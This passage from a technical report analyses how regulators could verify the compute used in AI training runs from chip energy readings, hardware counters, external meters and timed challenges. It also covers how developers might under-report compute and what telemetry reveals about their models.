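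The values being multiplied can greatly change how much energy a chip uses. Tao and colleagues cite a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying random matrices than multiplying matrices of one fixed value. It also ran about 4% slower on the random matrices, so the same number of operations took about 74% more energy. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports power differences of up to 100 W between constant and random data on newer chips.

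#### Data location

Data location barely mattered in the A100 test because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times after reading it. It matters much more when a chip does little arithmetic per byte. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit tensor-core operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit it moves to or from HBM, which is about 93 pJ per byte. Dividing by the arithmetic intensity gives the memory's share of the cost:

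| Operations per byte | Example | Memory energy per operation | With 0.52 pJ for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Forward pass in training | 0.5 pJ | 1.0 pJ |
| 67 | Generating 100 answers at once with the reference model | 1.4 pJ | 1.9 pJ |
| 1 | Generating one answer at a time | 93 pJ | 94 pJ |

A verifier who applied the reference run's 1.6 pJ to the last row would report nearly 60 times the actual number of operations, even before counting overhead. Energy readings are therefore likely to overstate the compute used to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, especially when the software generates few answers at once.

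#### Voltage

A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so each operation uses more energy. Kimpson and colleagues could not test this because their computing centre did not let them set the clock. Ujeniya and colleagues provide some evidence by limiting the power of 16 H100s in steps from 200 W to 700 W. Between 500 W and 700 W, each extra 100 W made 64-bit matrix multiplication only about 10% faster. Going from 500 W to 700 W therefore takes 40% more power for about 21% more speed, so each operation uses about 16% more energy. Operators often cap power to save electricity, so a verifier would see this variation among honest developers too.

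### How much a power reading leaves uncertain

Kimpson and colleagues combined these ranges into an upper limit on the uncertainty in a power reading. They assume a perfect meter, and a verifier who can confirm that the declared work ran in its declared number format. Because the verifier doesn't know exactly what that work cost, some of the measured energy could have gone to other operations:

unexplained operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per additional operation

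For 16-bit work on an A100, the energy per operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The researchers measured overhead in several idle states, from a chip with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work. The overhead varied by 41.2 W after they allowed for meter error.

The lowest energy per additional operation had to exclude overhead, because a chip that is already running does not incur it again. The researchers therefore added different amounts of work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. For 8-bit multiplication of zeros, they used 0.51 pJ per operation as a cautious lower limit.

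Time sets a second limit, because the additional operations must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work widens the energy range but leaves less time. The two limits meet when the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The additional operations could then amount to 1.16 times everything the chip could do at its 16-bit peak in the same period. The figure can exceed one because the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high.

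This limit of 1.16 times the chip's capacity assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at the same time, which may be impossible. To test how much of the uncertainty was real, the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. In the pair that differed most, one run also performed additional operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true uncertainty is between 0.41 and 1.16.

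More information reduces the upper limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it and adds another.

| Added condition | What it narrows | Unexplained operations ÷ capacity | Same share of the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Energy per declared operation, to 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared work re-run on the verifier's hardware | Range of energy per declared operation, to about 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
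| Other work costs at least as much as two tested transformer configurations | Lowest energy per additional operation, from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Program and data in memory throughout | Overhead range, from 41.2 W to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last column is only an illustration, since the measurements come from single A100s and the researchers have no version of the limit for many chips at once. Only the strictest row leaves less than 10²⁵ operations unexplained, which suggests how demanding the EU threshold would be.

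Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure the energy it uses, including the effect of the data values. This only helps if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1, and no independent method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. With the clock speed known, the limit is about 0.34, assuming a remaining difference of 0.05 pJ between the two sets of hardware. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but a difference of 0.2 pJ between different kinds of chip would raise the limit to about 0.54.

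The condition on other work is an assumption about what the chip might have been doing. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use on a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, converted mostly to 8-bit arithmetic and running on real text. Its operations used about five times as much energy as multiplying zeros, but some other useful computation could use less. If the verifier assumes instead that any other work used 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the value in the first row falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

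The last row excludes the overhead of a cold chip, because a chip that worked throughout the period was never cold. A trusted reading of the overhead would lower the limit further, to 0.030.

### Estimates for ordinary training jobs

Estimates are much more accurate when the verifier can calibrate the meter on similar jobs. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher estimated the training compute of small language models on two V100s joined by NVLink. The estimator used three signals (power, memory activity and NVLink traffic) in one linear formula:

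operations = (energy above idle − *a* × memory traffic − *b* × link traffic − overhead × time) ÷ energy per operation

The constants *a* and *b* represent the energy used to move data. The researcher fitted them, along with the overhead and the energy per operation, to jobs of known size. Software determined that size by calculating the number of operations in the model from the shapes of its matrices.

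The test covered 88 training configurations with different model sizes, batch sizes and text lengths, each run ten times. All of them used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher repeatedly fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest.

The median error was 15.1% with all three signals. Leaving out NVLink traffic made no difference, and using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%. One likely reason is that the jobs were similar enough that energy already reflected most of the variation in data movement, so the extra signals mainly added noise. A small neural network that used all three signals and each job's length reduced the error to 10.4%. Deliberately unusual workloads raised the error.

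In an earlier test, the same researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that draws at most 25 W. The mean error was 4.5% over 21 configurations, all in 32-bit arithmetic, but 59% of the random splits included at least one job with an error above 10%.

These errors are small enough to be useful. The median error of 12.9% is well within the EU's tolerance. For the reference run of 6.3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, it would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the EU threshold. But half of the estimates had larger errors, and the three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many configurations.

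Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, worked in the other direction, trying to predict a GPU's power from its MFU so that engineers could estimate a cluster's electricity use before building it. They ran almost 3,000 training jobs on six types of GPU, covering three model families, three number formats and seven batch sizes. A straight line fitted to each type of GPU predicted its power with an average error of roughly 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, although they measured this error on the same runs they used to fit the lines.

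A verifier has to use the fitted line in reverse, estimating MFU from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 W, and jobs with the largest batches averaged 307 W at 28% MFU. The A100's average power error of 11% is then about 34 W, which corresponds to 7.5 points of MFU, or more than a quarter of the compute. With an error of 1%, the compute estimate would be off by only 2–3%, but the verifier would need to know the number format and batch size.

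When the A100 processed one text at a time, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 28% to 0.4%, but its power fell only from 307 W to 189 W, so each model FLOP took over 40 times as much energy. Across all the A100 jobs, power followed GPU utilization (the share of time in which any program is running) more closely than it followed MFU. On such a varied set of jobs, an energy meter partly measures how long the GPU was active.

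### Why the two kinds of result differ

The V100 experiment produced typical errors of 10–15%, while Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading could miss more than a chip's full capacity. These results are compatible because the V100 estimator was tested on jobs that closely resembled the ones it learned from. All the jobs ran on the same two GPUs, used the same training script and number format, and trained on random tokens, which kept most causes of variation in energy per operation nearly constant.

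Kimpson and colleagues instead let each cause take any value the verifier could not rule out, without estimating how likely each value is. An honest developer's run would almost never come close to the resulting limit, but a verifier who suspects dishonesty cannot assume that the calibration jobs resemble the real one.

Domestic regulators could use energy to estimate compute if developers declare their number format and help with calibration on their own hardware. For a treaty between rivals, the estimate is too uncertain to be the main measurement, but it may still be useful as a check on other counters.

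### The accuracy of power sensors

So far, most of the uncertainty has come from converting energy to operations, but the sensors also add some error. On most modern data-centre GPUs, a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across a small resistor of known resistance. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied these sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and used an external meter to check the ones they could physically access.

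NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power, and usually within 5%. For a chip drawing 700 W, a 5% error is 35 W. They attribute the error to variation in the resistors. Each GPU's readings still rose almost perfectly in line with the true power, so comparisons between jobs on one GPU are reliable.

If every sensor in the reference cluster read 5% low, the total would be short by 1.5 GWh, enough energy for about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. But the errors differ between GPUs, so they should mostly cancel over 20,480 chips. They would not cancel if a whole batch of resistors had the same fault, so inspectors should test a sample of chips against an external meter.

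Gaps in the sensor's coverage cause another error. Yang and colleagues found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 covered only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When power rose and fell in a regular 100-millisecond cycle, repeated energy measurements of the same short job had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Shifting the job's timing during the measurement reduced this to under 5%. Over 90 days the gaps should cause little error, unless the work's power cycle stays synchronized with the sensor.

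A meter could use NVIDIA's running total of energy, in millijoules, instead of adding up power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this total because power readings averaged over a second miss short phases of work. However, NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the total on the A100, and Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify whether it has the same gaps as the power readings. A purpose-built meter should measure continuously and have a stated accuracy.

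Comparisons of GPU power sensors with external meters are encouraging. Enskat and Wiesner found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the two sets of readings on two GPUs (R² above 0.99). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) collected 13,571 pairs of readings from a GPU and a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt on the GPU's sensor corresponded to an additional 0.97 W at the wall, on top of about 76 W for the rest of the computer.

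Anyone with physical access can still tamper with the on-board sensor. Yang and colleagues mention that overclocking enthusiasts have altered the resistors to let their GPUs draw more than the official power limit. An external meter would still record the full power, but it would also record everything else on the same supply. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) lists fans, storage drives, the power supply and voltage-conversion losses among the power draws in a server, in addition to the processors and memory.

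*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulations that changes in a whole facility's power over time can reveal whether training is taking place. Estimating how much training took place still requires subtracting overhead, which for a facility includes cooling. Even for a single chip, overhead accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty under the strictest conditions in the table.

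## Checking the counters against one another

A developer can make a single reading look low, but to pass a cross-check it has to falsify several readings consistently. A verifier can list the relations that accurate readings must satisfy and set a tolerance for each. The verifier should also decide in advance what each violation would mean, because some prove that a reading is wrong and others only justify a question.

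### Hard limits

Hard limits follow from the hardware and hold for every workload. The table applies five of them to one chip in the reference cluster, assuming the chip is active for all 90 days and performs 200 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory.

| Hard limit | Limit for one chip | Reading in the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations ≤ peak throughput × active time | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
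| Memory bytes ≤ memory bandwidth × time | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| NVLink bytes, sent and received ≤ link bandwidth × time | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy ≤ maximum power × time | 5.4 × 10⁹ J | 5.4 × 10⁹ J |
| Active time + idle time = elapsed time | 7.8 million seconds | 7.8 million seconds |

No workload can break these limits, so a violation means that a reading is false or that the verifier has assumed the wrong specification, such as the 16-bit peak for a chip that was using 8-bit numbers. The tolerance only has to cover sensor error, small differences in timing between counters, and the few per cent by which some chips exceed their published peak.

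Most of these limits catch readings that are too high, while a developer near a threshold wants readings that are low. The limits are still useful because a low reading on one counter restricts how high another can plausibly be. At its peak rate, a reference chip needs at least 3.5 million seconds to execute 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. If its counters show that many operations but only 3 million active seconds, at least one reading must be wrong. A developer who wants to understate active time by that much therefore has to understate operations too.

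Link counters can also be checked against one another. Within a closed group of chips, the bytes sent should equal the bytes received, unless a switch adds or copies data on the way. A false count from one chip would therefore not match its neighbours' counts.

Engineers should test even obvious relations between counters on real hardware before anyone relies on them. *CounterPoint* (2026), a study of event counters in processors, found that one expected relation did not always hold on Intel's Haswell chips. It also warns that noise can hide violations when a chip has to alternate between counters.

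### Soft ratios

A soft ratio compares two readings whose relation depends on the workload. The most useful ones are joules, memory bytes and link bytes per counted operation. The verifier runs many known jobs to find the honest range of each ratio.

The width of that range determines how much a false report can leave out. Suppose honest energy per operation lies between a low and a high value, and *w* is the high value divided by the low one. A developer who divides the operation count by *s* multiplies the energy per operation by *s*. The report passes as long as the result stays at or below the high value, so the largest *s* that can pass is *w*, and only if the true ratio was at the bottom of the range. Therefore:

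largest share of operations that can go missing = 1 − 1/*w*

If the normal ratio between another counter and the operation count spans a factor of two, half the operations could go unreported without failing the check. Memory bytes per operation can differ 200-fold between training and generating text, so almost any operation count would pass a check against memory traffic. Bytes sent between chips per operation are little better, since doubling the batch halves the gradient traffic for the same compute. Energy per operation has the narrowest range of the three, provided the verifier knows something about the job.

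### A report with half the operations

Suppose the operator of the reference cluster reports 3.55 × 10²⁵ executed operations when the true figure is 7.1 × 10²⁵, and does not change any other reading. The unreported half corresponds to about 3.15 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, or about three times the EU threshold.

This report violates no hard limit. It implies the chips worked at 22.5% of peak, which is ordinary for published training jobs. But the cluster still used 31 GWh, so the energy per operation rises from 1.6 to 3.1 pJ.

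That may not be enough to reject the report, because the energy per operation of honest 16-bit work on an A100 varies twofold. The verifier would have to measure the range separately for the reference chips, which are H100s. If that range were equally wide and the reference run were at the bottom, 3.1 pJ would be at the top and so consistent with honest work.

More information about the job narrows the range. The table uses the A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues to illustrate this.

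| What the verifier knows | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation | Largest share that can go missing | Same share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the job | 37 | 97% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Number format | 3.0 | 67% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Number format and clock speed | 2.0 | 50% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Both, plus the result of re-running the work on the same model of chip | 1.03 | 3% | 2 × 10²⁴ |

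The first two rows include the estimated factor for voltage, which depends on the clock speed. Supply voltages vary by roughly 10% either way, and energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the factor is (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

In the third row, a halved count passes only if the true energy per operation was at the bottom of the range. In the A100 tests, multiplying zeros gave the lowest energy per operation, and realistic data was close to the top. A verifier who had calibrated the check on H100s and knew both the format and the clock could therefore reject a halved count from almost any serious training run. Smaller omissions would be harder to catch without a re-run.

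Clock speed is the harder of the two to establish. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could attest to its own speed, the data centre could lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use.

Enskat and Wiesner's separate fits showed that batch size matters too. Text length made no measurable difference at the two lengths they tried, so a developer might not have to disclose it.

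Their results also show that the check's usefulness depends on the chip. The L4, a small NVIDIA GPU designed for inference, has a power limit of 72 W and draws about 64 W when idle. With only about 8 W between idle and full load, its energy reading would barely change if the chip did half as much work.

### Why ratios need an anchor

The halved report was open to challenge because the energy reading stayed the same. If someone instead halves every reading, the cluster reports 3.55 × 10²⁵ operations, 15.5 GWh, and half the bytes and active seconds. Energy per operation is still 1.6 pJ and every other ratio is also unchanged, so the readings look like those of an honest run half as long.

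Adding more counters does not solve this problem. Six counters give 15 pairwise ratios, but a factor that multiplies all six counts cancels out of every ratio.

Electricity grids have a similar weakness. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from more meters than they need, then check the residuals, the differences between the readings and the values expected from the estimated state. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) explains that this method has great difficulty detecting false readings that are physically consistent with one another. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes how operators can prevent undetectable falsification of chosen quantities by securing a suitable set of meters, without having to protect every meter.

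The equivalent for a compute meter is an absolute anchor, meaning a reading that the developer cannot scale down with the rest. An external power meter could provide one. If it shows that the chips used 31 GWh, the on-chip energy reading of 15.5 GWh is false. If the developer then corrects the energy reading but not the operation count, the energy per operation rises to 3.1 pJ again. The anchor is therefore only as precise as the tolerance on that ratio.

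The verifier also has to allow for fans, cooling and other equipment on the same supply. Suppose the meter shows 41 GWh for the whole site, and this equipment accounts for a quarter of it. A developer that reported 15.5 GWh for the chips would have to claim that the other equipment used over 60% of the total.

A chip count with a trusted clock is another possible anchor. It establishes that 20,480 chips were present for 90 days, or 44 million chip-hours, which limits how much computation the cluster could have done. It cannot show how much of that time the chips were working, so the developer in this example could claim that they sat idle half the time. To test that claim, the verifier needs a power reading or some way to check whether a supposedly idle chip is busy.

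### Counters that fail together

Agreement between counters is weak evidence if one fault could change them all. Suppose each of three readings has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1%. If the counters share a component that can alter all three readings, the chance may be close to 10%.

The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine readings available from today's GPUs, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCIe traffic. They come from different parts of the GPU, but all nine reach the user through NVIDIA's management library, so anyone who could alter what that library returns could change all of them consistently.

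Some counters can also be wrong for the same reason. For example, tensor-core cycle counts and any measure of active time in clock cycles depend on the same clock, so a fault in it would affect both.

The manufacturer is a common point of failure too. Ansari considers it implausible for even a state to open and modify thousands of chips one by one, and sees supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat. A flaw inserted during design or production would be in every chip of that production run. Comparing those chips would not reveal the flaw, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

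Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and checking that their outputs agree. With three, the system could follow the majority when one disagrees. This would protect against a faulty or compromised processor, but all three would still give the same wrong output if they relied on one false counter.

Independent sources can also reveal honest mistakes. The hardware counters exposed the error in the training job's reported utilization of 54.27% because they did not depend on the software's formula.

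### Protected on-chip counters

The strongest argument for on-chip counters is that they can count operations directly and separate them by number format. Signals that stay inside the main chip are also much harder to alter than signals on a circuit board. Petrie and Aarne add that a guarantee processor on the same chip would be difficult to leave out during manufacture.

Protected counters could also track operations across a whole cluster. In the proposed design, each chip's guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations performed by every chip whose data has reached it. When a chip sends data, it attaches its log. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher of the two counts. Storing each chip's count separately prevents double counting.

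At 28 bytes per chip, the log for the reference cluster would take about 0.6 MB, which is tiny compared with the 12.5 GB of gradients each chip sends per training step. The verifier could also use the copies to tell that something was wrong if a chip later reported a lower total than its neighbours had already recorded.

The weakness is that every reading passes through hardware in the operator's possession. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant connections and trusted monitoring firmware this requires do not yet exist. According to Ansari, the H100's existing protections are designed for cloud customers who share hardware, and they do not cover physical attacks on the GPU. He argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would cost companies more than compliance and tampering by a state would leave evidence that inspectors could find.

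### External meters

An external meter avoids these problems because its readings never pass through the operator's chips or software, but total energy is a weak measure of computation.

How the current varies over time can provide more evidence, at least about what kind of work is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of an H200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was inference on a small language model, with periods of idling. He fitted a detector only to recordings of that work, with no examples of training, and had it flag anything that looked different.

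The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

This would help with the report that halves every reading, because the developer has to claim that busy chips were idle. It would help less with a false operation count for declared training, since the current would look like training either way. The experiment also used a single GPU and a model of only 168 million parameters, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

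### Timed challenges

A third approach does without trusted counters altogether. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues proposed sending a GPU a computation, timing the answer and checking that it is correct. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer takes longer. They designed four kinds of challenge for different parts of the chip:

- A search for a number whose hash (a scrambled digest that nobody can predict without computing it) falls below a target. This keeps many of the GPU's cores and much of its memory bandwidth busy.
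- A similar puzzle based on multiplying large matrices, which uses the tensor cores.
- A long chain of squarings in which each step needs the previous result. The chip can run many chains at once, but cannot finish any one of them early by adding more cores.
- A calculation on a large block of random data that the chip must keep in its high-bandwidth memory.

The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to training. In the H100 tests, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes 7 × 10¹³ operations and at least 71 milliseconds at the chip's 16-bit peak. The verifier can check the result by multiplying the matrices by random vectors and comparing the products. Five rounds of this take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the original multiplication, and a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

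Running language models on the same chip lengthened the response times, and models that used the tensor cores more heavily lengthened them more. But the timings vary a lot even on an idle chip, because the hash and matrix puzzles both involve a random search. Their solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier would need about 100 puzzles to estimate the average time to within 10%. The chain of squarings gave much more consistent timings in tests on a T4.

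The memory challenge needs fewer attempts. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and sent challenges at unpredictable times. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, the model displaced part of the data and the delay was clearly visible.

This test requires a chip to hold 60 GB of data in memory. It could not run alongside the reference training job, because the model's training state alone takes up 50 GB of each chip's 80 GB. That makes the test useful for checking chips that are supposed to be idle, since a chip holding the 60 GB would have too little room left for its share of the training run.

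Challenges could also strengthen a chip count as an anchor. If the developer claims that the chips were idle half the time, about half of the challenges sent at random moments should reach them while they are idle. If the claim were true, ten challenges in a row would all reach a busy chip only about once in 1,000 tries.

That calculation assumes that each challenge gives the right answer, which nobody has established. Monfared and colleagues do not report false-alarm or miss rates, and they leave adaptation by a dishonest operator to future work. Three of the four challenges also use extra power and slow legitimate work if they run continuously. Their method can tell GPU models apart by small rounding differences, but it cannot identify an individual chip.

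On-chip counters measure operations most directly, while an external meter can provide a reference reading that the operator's firmware cannot change. Challenges require no new hardware, so they can test claims about idle chips in the meantime.

### False alarms and honest explanations

An unusual ratio often has an innocent cause. New software may move fewer bytes for the same arithmetic, or a forgotten debugging setting may leave the tensor cores idle. Reinforcement learning can produce the same 3.1 pJ per operation as the halved count.

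Suppose the reference cluster actually spends 65% of its time generating answers. While generating, the chips perform operations at one-thirtieth of their training rate and use 80% of their memory bandwidth. Assume they draw 60% of their training power, which is roughly what Enskat and Wiesner measured when chips processed one text at a time.

| | Reference run | Halved operation count | Honest run with 65% generation |
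|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 1.6 pJ | 3.1 pJ | 3.1 pJ |
| Memory bytes per 1,000 operations | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Memory bytes per joule | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Average power per chip | 700 W | 700 W | 520 W |

Falsifying only the operation count doubles every ratio that has operations in the denominator and leaves the last two rows unchanged. The honest run changes all four rows by different amounts. The verifier can use this pattern to decide which explanation to investigate, though the pattern alone is not proof.

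Large clusters produce many false alarms even when each test is fairly reliable. If the verifier checks five ratios on every chip, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of honest chips, or 1,000 in the reference cluster, will fail at least one check. It makes more sense to start with the cluster's totals, where random errors partly cancel, and look at individual chips only if the totals seem wrong.

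Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the 20,480 chips would generate about 5 million false alarms in 90 days. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but someone would have to establish that rate before using such a monitor at scale.

A check that never raises an alarm may have too wide a tolerance. Kimpson left some of the declared work out of the recordings used to fit the detector, but included idling in those used to set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. He recommends testing the monitor on known training. In that test, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training, while the working one flagged 100%.

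A verifier can test ratio checks in the same way, by feeding them genuine readings with the operation count halved. If the altered report passes, the tolerance is too wide to catch that kind of fraud.

An honest developer may not want to clear a false alarm by revealing what the chips were doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the alarm with a small, harmless job that the verifier is free to inspect.

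## What each counter discloses about the customer

Companies will resist a meter that reveals too much about their work, even if it is accurate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chip owners could lose trade secrets and that governments could use the hardware for surveillance. How much a meter discloses depends on what it counts and how often it records. The next section covers the recording interval. This section compares only the quantities counted, so it assumes that the meter reports one total per job, summed over all the chips.

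### What one total reveals

| Quantity | Total for the reference run | What an informed reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | 40 million chip-hours | Spending on chips |
| Executed operations | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | Size of the job |
| Tensor-core cycles | 1.7 × 10²² | Size of the job, if the reader knows the number format |
| Memory traffic | 3.5 × 10²³ bytes | Very little without an operation count |
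| Memory held at peak | At most 1.6 PB | Upper limit on the model's size |
| Interconnect bytes sent | 6.0 × 10²¹ over NVLink, 4.4 × 10²⁰ between servers | How the developer divided the model |
| Energy | 31 GWh | Size of the job, very roughly |

*Memory traffic assumes 200 operations per byte.*

Active time mainly reveals commercial information. If chips rent for $2 an hour, 40 million chip-hours cost $80 million. The total chip-hours for a cloud company's fleet would give competitors a good idea of its sales.

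An operation count also reveals business volume, and does so more precisely when the reader knows which model the company serves. Processing a token for a customer takes about two operations per parameter. A company that serves the 400-billion-parameter reference model and executes 10²⁴ operations in a quarter has therefore processed about 1.25 trillion tokens. An analyst could multiply that by the company's published prices to estimate its revenue.

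A single memory-occupancy figure for a job has to be a peak or an average. If the reference developer sharded everything across the cluster, the training state would take up 7.2 TB. At 10 to 18 bytes per parameter, that would correspond to 400 to 720 billion parameters. Most readings would include other data too, so they would give only an upper limit on the parameter count.

The two link totals reveal more together than separately. The reference chips send about 14 times as many bytes over NVLink as between servers. This suggests that the developer used tensor parallelism, splitting individual layers among the chips in each server, because a layout without it would produce a very different ratio. Developers put a lot of engineering effort into these layouts and may not want competitors to learn them.

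Energy discloses the least. The wide variation in energy per operation makes it a poor measure of compute, but also protects the customer.

### How harmless totals combine

A total that reveals little alone can reveal much more next to another one. Rearranging the formula for model FLOP gives the number of training tokens:

D ≈ C ÷ (6 × P)

Many developers publish the parameter count, P, but not the amount of training data, which can be estimated by dividing the number of executed operations by 6P. For the reference model, dividing 7.1 × 10²⁵ operations by 6 × 400 billion gives about 30 trillion tokens. The true number is 26 trillion. The estimate is too high only because the count includes padding, recomputation and repeated steps.

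Someone who reads the counters may be able to estimate roughly how large the model is and how much data the developer used, without a published figure. For the fully sharded model above, the memory reading gives a range for the model's size, and combining that range with the operation count gives 16 to 30 trillion training tokens.

Other pairs reveal parts of the training method:

- Operations divided by tensor-core cycles give the number format, or a good indication of the mix if the developer used several.
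- Operations divided by gradient bytes give the number of tokens each replica processes per step. The reference run's readings imply about 114,000, and the true figure is 100,000.
- Operations divided by energy also hint at the number format, but less reliably.

Someone who sees only total operations and total memory traffic often can't tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* examined 286 configurations on an H100 that involved no training, most of them ordinary inference. In 101 of them (35.3%), the arithmetic intensity, which is operations divided by memory traffic, fell within the range for training. Processing prompts in 32-bit arithmetic came especially close to training.

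These ratios create a dilemma for the designer because a verifier also uses them to catch false readings. The meter can partly resolve it by doing some arithmetic on the chip before reporting. For example, it needs a separate counter for each number format to calculate the operations correctly, but it can release only the total. The verifier then gets an accurate count without learning which formats the developer used.

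### Inferring a model from detailed readings

Research on stealing or identifying models mostly uses readings much more detailed than a total per job. Counters read separately for each kernel are the most informative, because a kernel often corresponds to one matrix multiplication in the model.

Passing one token through a square weight matrix in the reference model takes 2 × 16,384² operations, or about 537 million. Someone who sees that count for a single kernel can work backwards to the model's width of 16,384. Counting how often the same sequence of kernels repeats gives the number of layers, 128. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 412 billion here. If several chips share a layer, the observer also has to work out how many chips share it. The total for the training run adds up the operations from all these kernels, and many combinations of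 model size and data could produce the same total.

In a study called Wave, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such readings can support oversight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training* reports that Wave identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. Collecting the readings made a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which is impractical for continuous monitoring, though someone trying to learn a model's size might need only a short sample.

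sept-usc's *Wave*, the public code repository for the study, shows how the check works. A company claims that its model has at least, or at most, a certain size. The software then searches for a model that would break the claim but still fit the readings. If a provider claims to serve at least 100 billion parameters and actually serves 80 billion, the search should find a smaller model that fits. The tests set the claims at 75% and 125% of the true size. They cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on an H100 and two consumer GPUs, and the tests of minimum size record the generation of only two tokens. Since these tests concern size, the 87–93% may describe how often the verdict on a claim was right, not how often the software named the right model.

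The Wave paper also considers companies that disguise a large model by splitting its matrix multiplications into smaller ones. Its data covers 14 variants of a model with a width of only 1,024, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. Wave doesn't need access to the weights, and the paper presents it as a privacy-preserving form of oversight. But if a check can reject a claimed size that is 25% off, its user can try different claims and estimate the true size about that closely.

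Coarser readings reveal simpler facts about the customer's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training* used nine readings, taken once a second without slowing the job, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The dataset had 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. The classifier first decides whether the work is machine learning at all, relying heavily on levels such as peak memory and average power. It then separates training from inference using only patterns over time, to avoid overfitting to particular chips and models. Those patterns would be lost if the chip reported only a single total.

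The researchers describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size), but someone with the readings may still be able to infer some of this information. The researchers report that the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of sharded training, although none of the nine readings counts NVLink bytes. It presumably detected the pattern through power or utilization, which would mean that leaving out a counter doesn't always hide what it would have measured.

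In *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling*, Son (2025) used GPU readings taken only once a second to infer what people were doing on virtual-reality headsets. The attack identified the app in use with over 99% accuracy, and virtual objects within apps with over 98%. Telling apps apart is easier than recovering the design of a language model, but the result shows that taking readings infrequently doesn't guarantee privacy.

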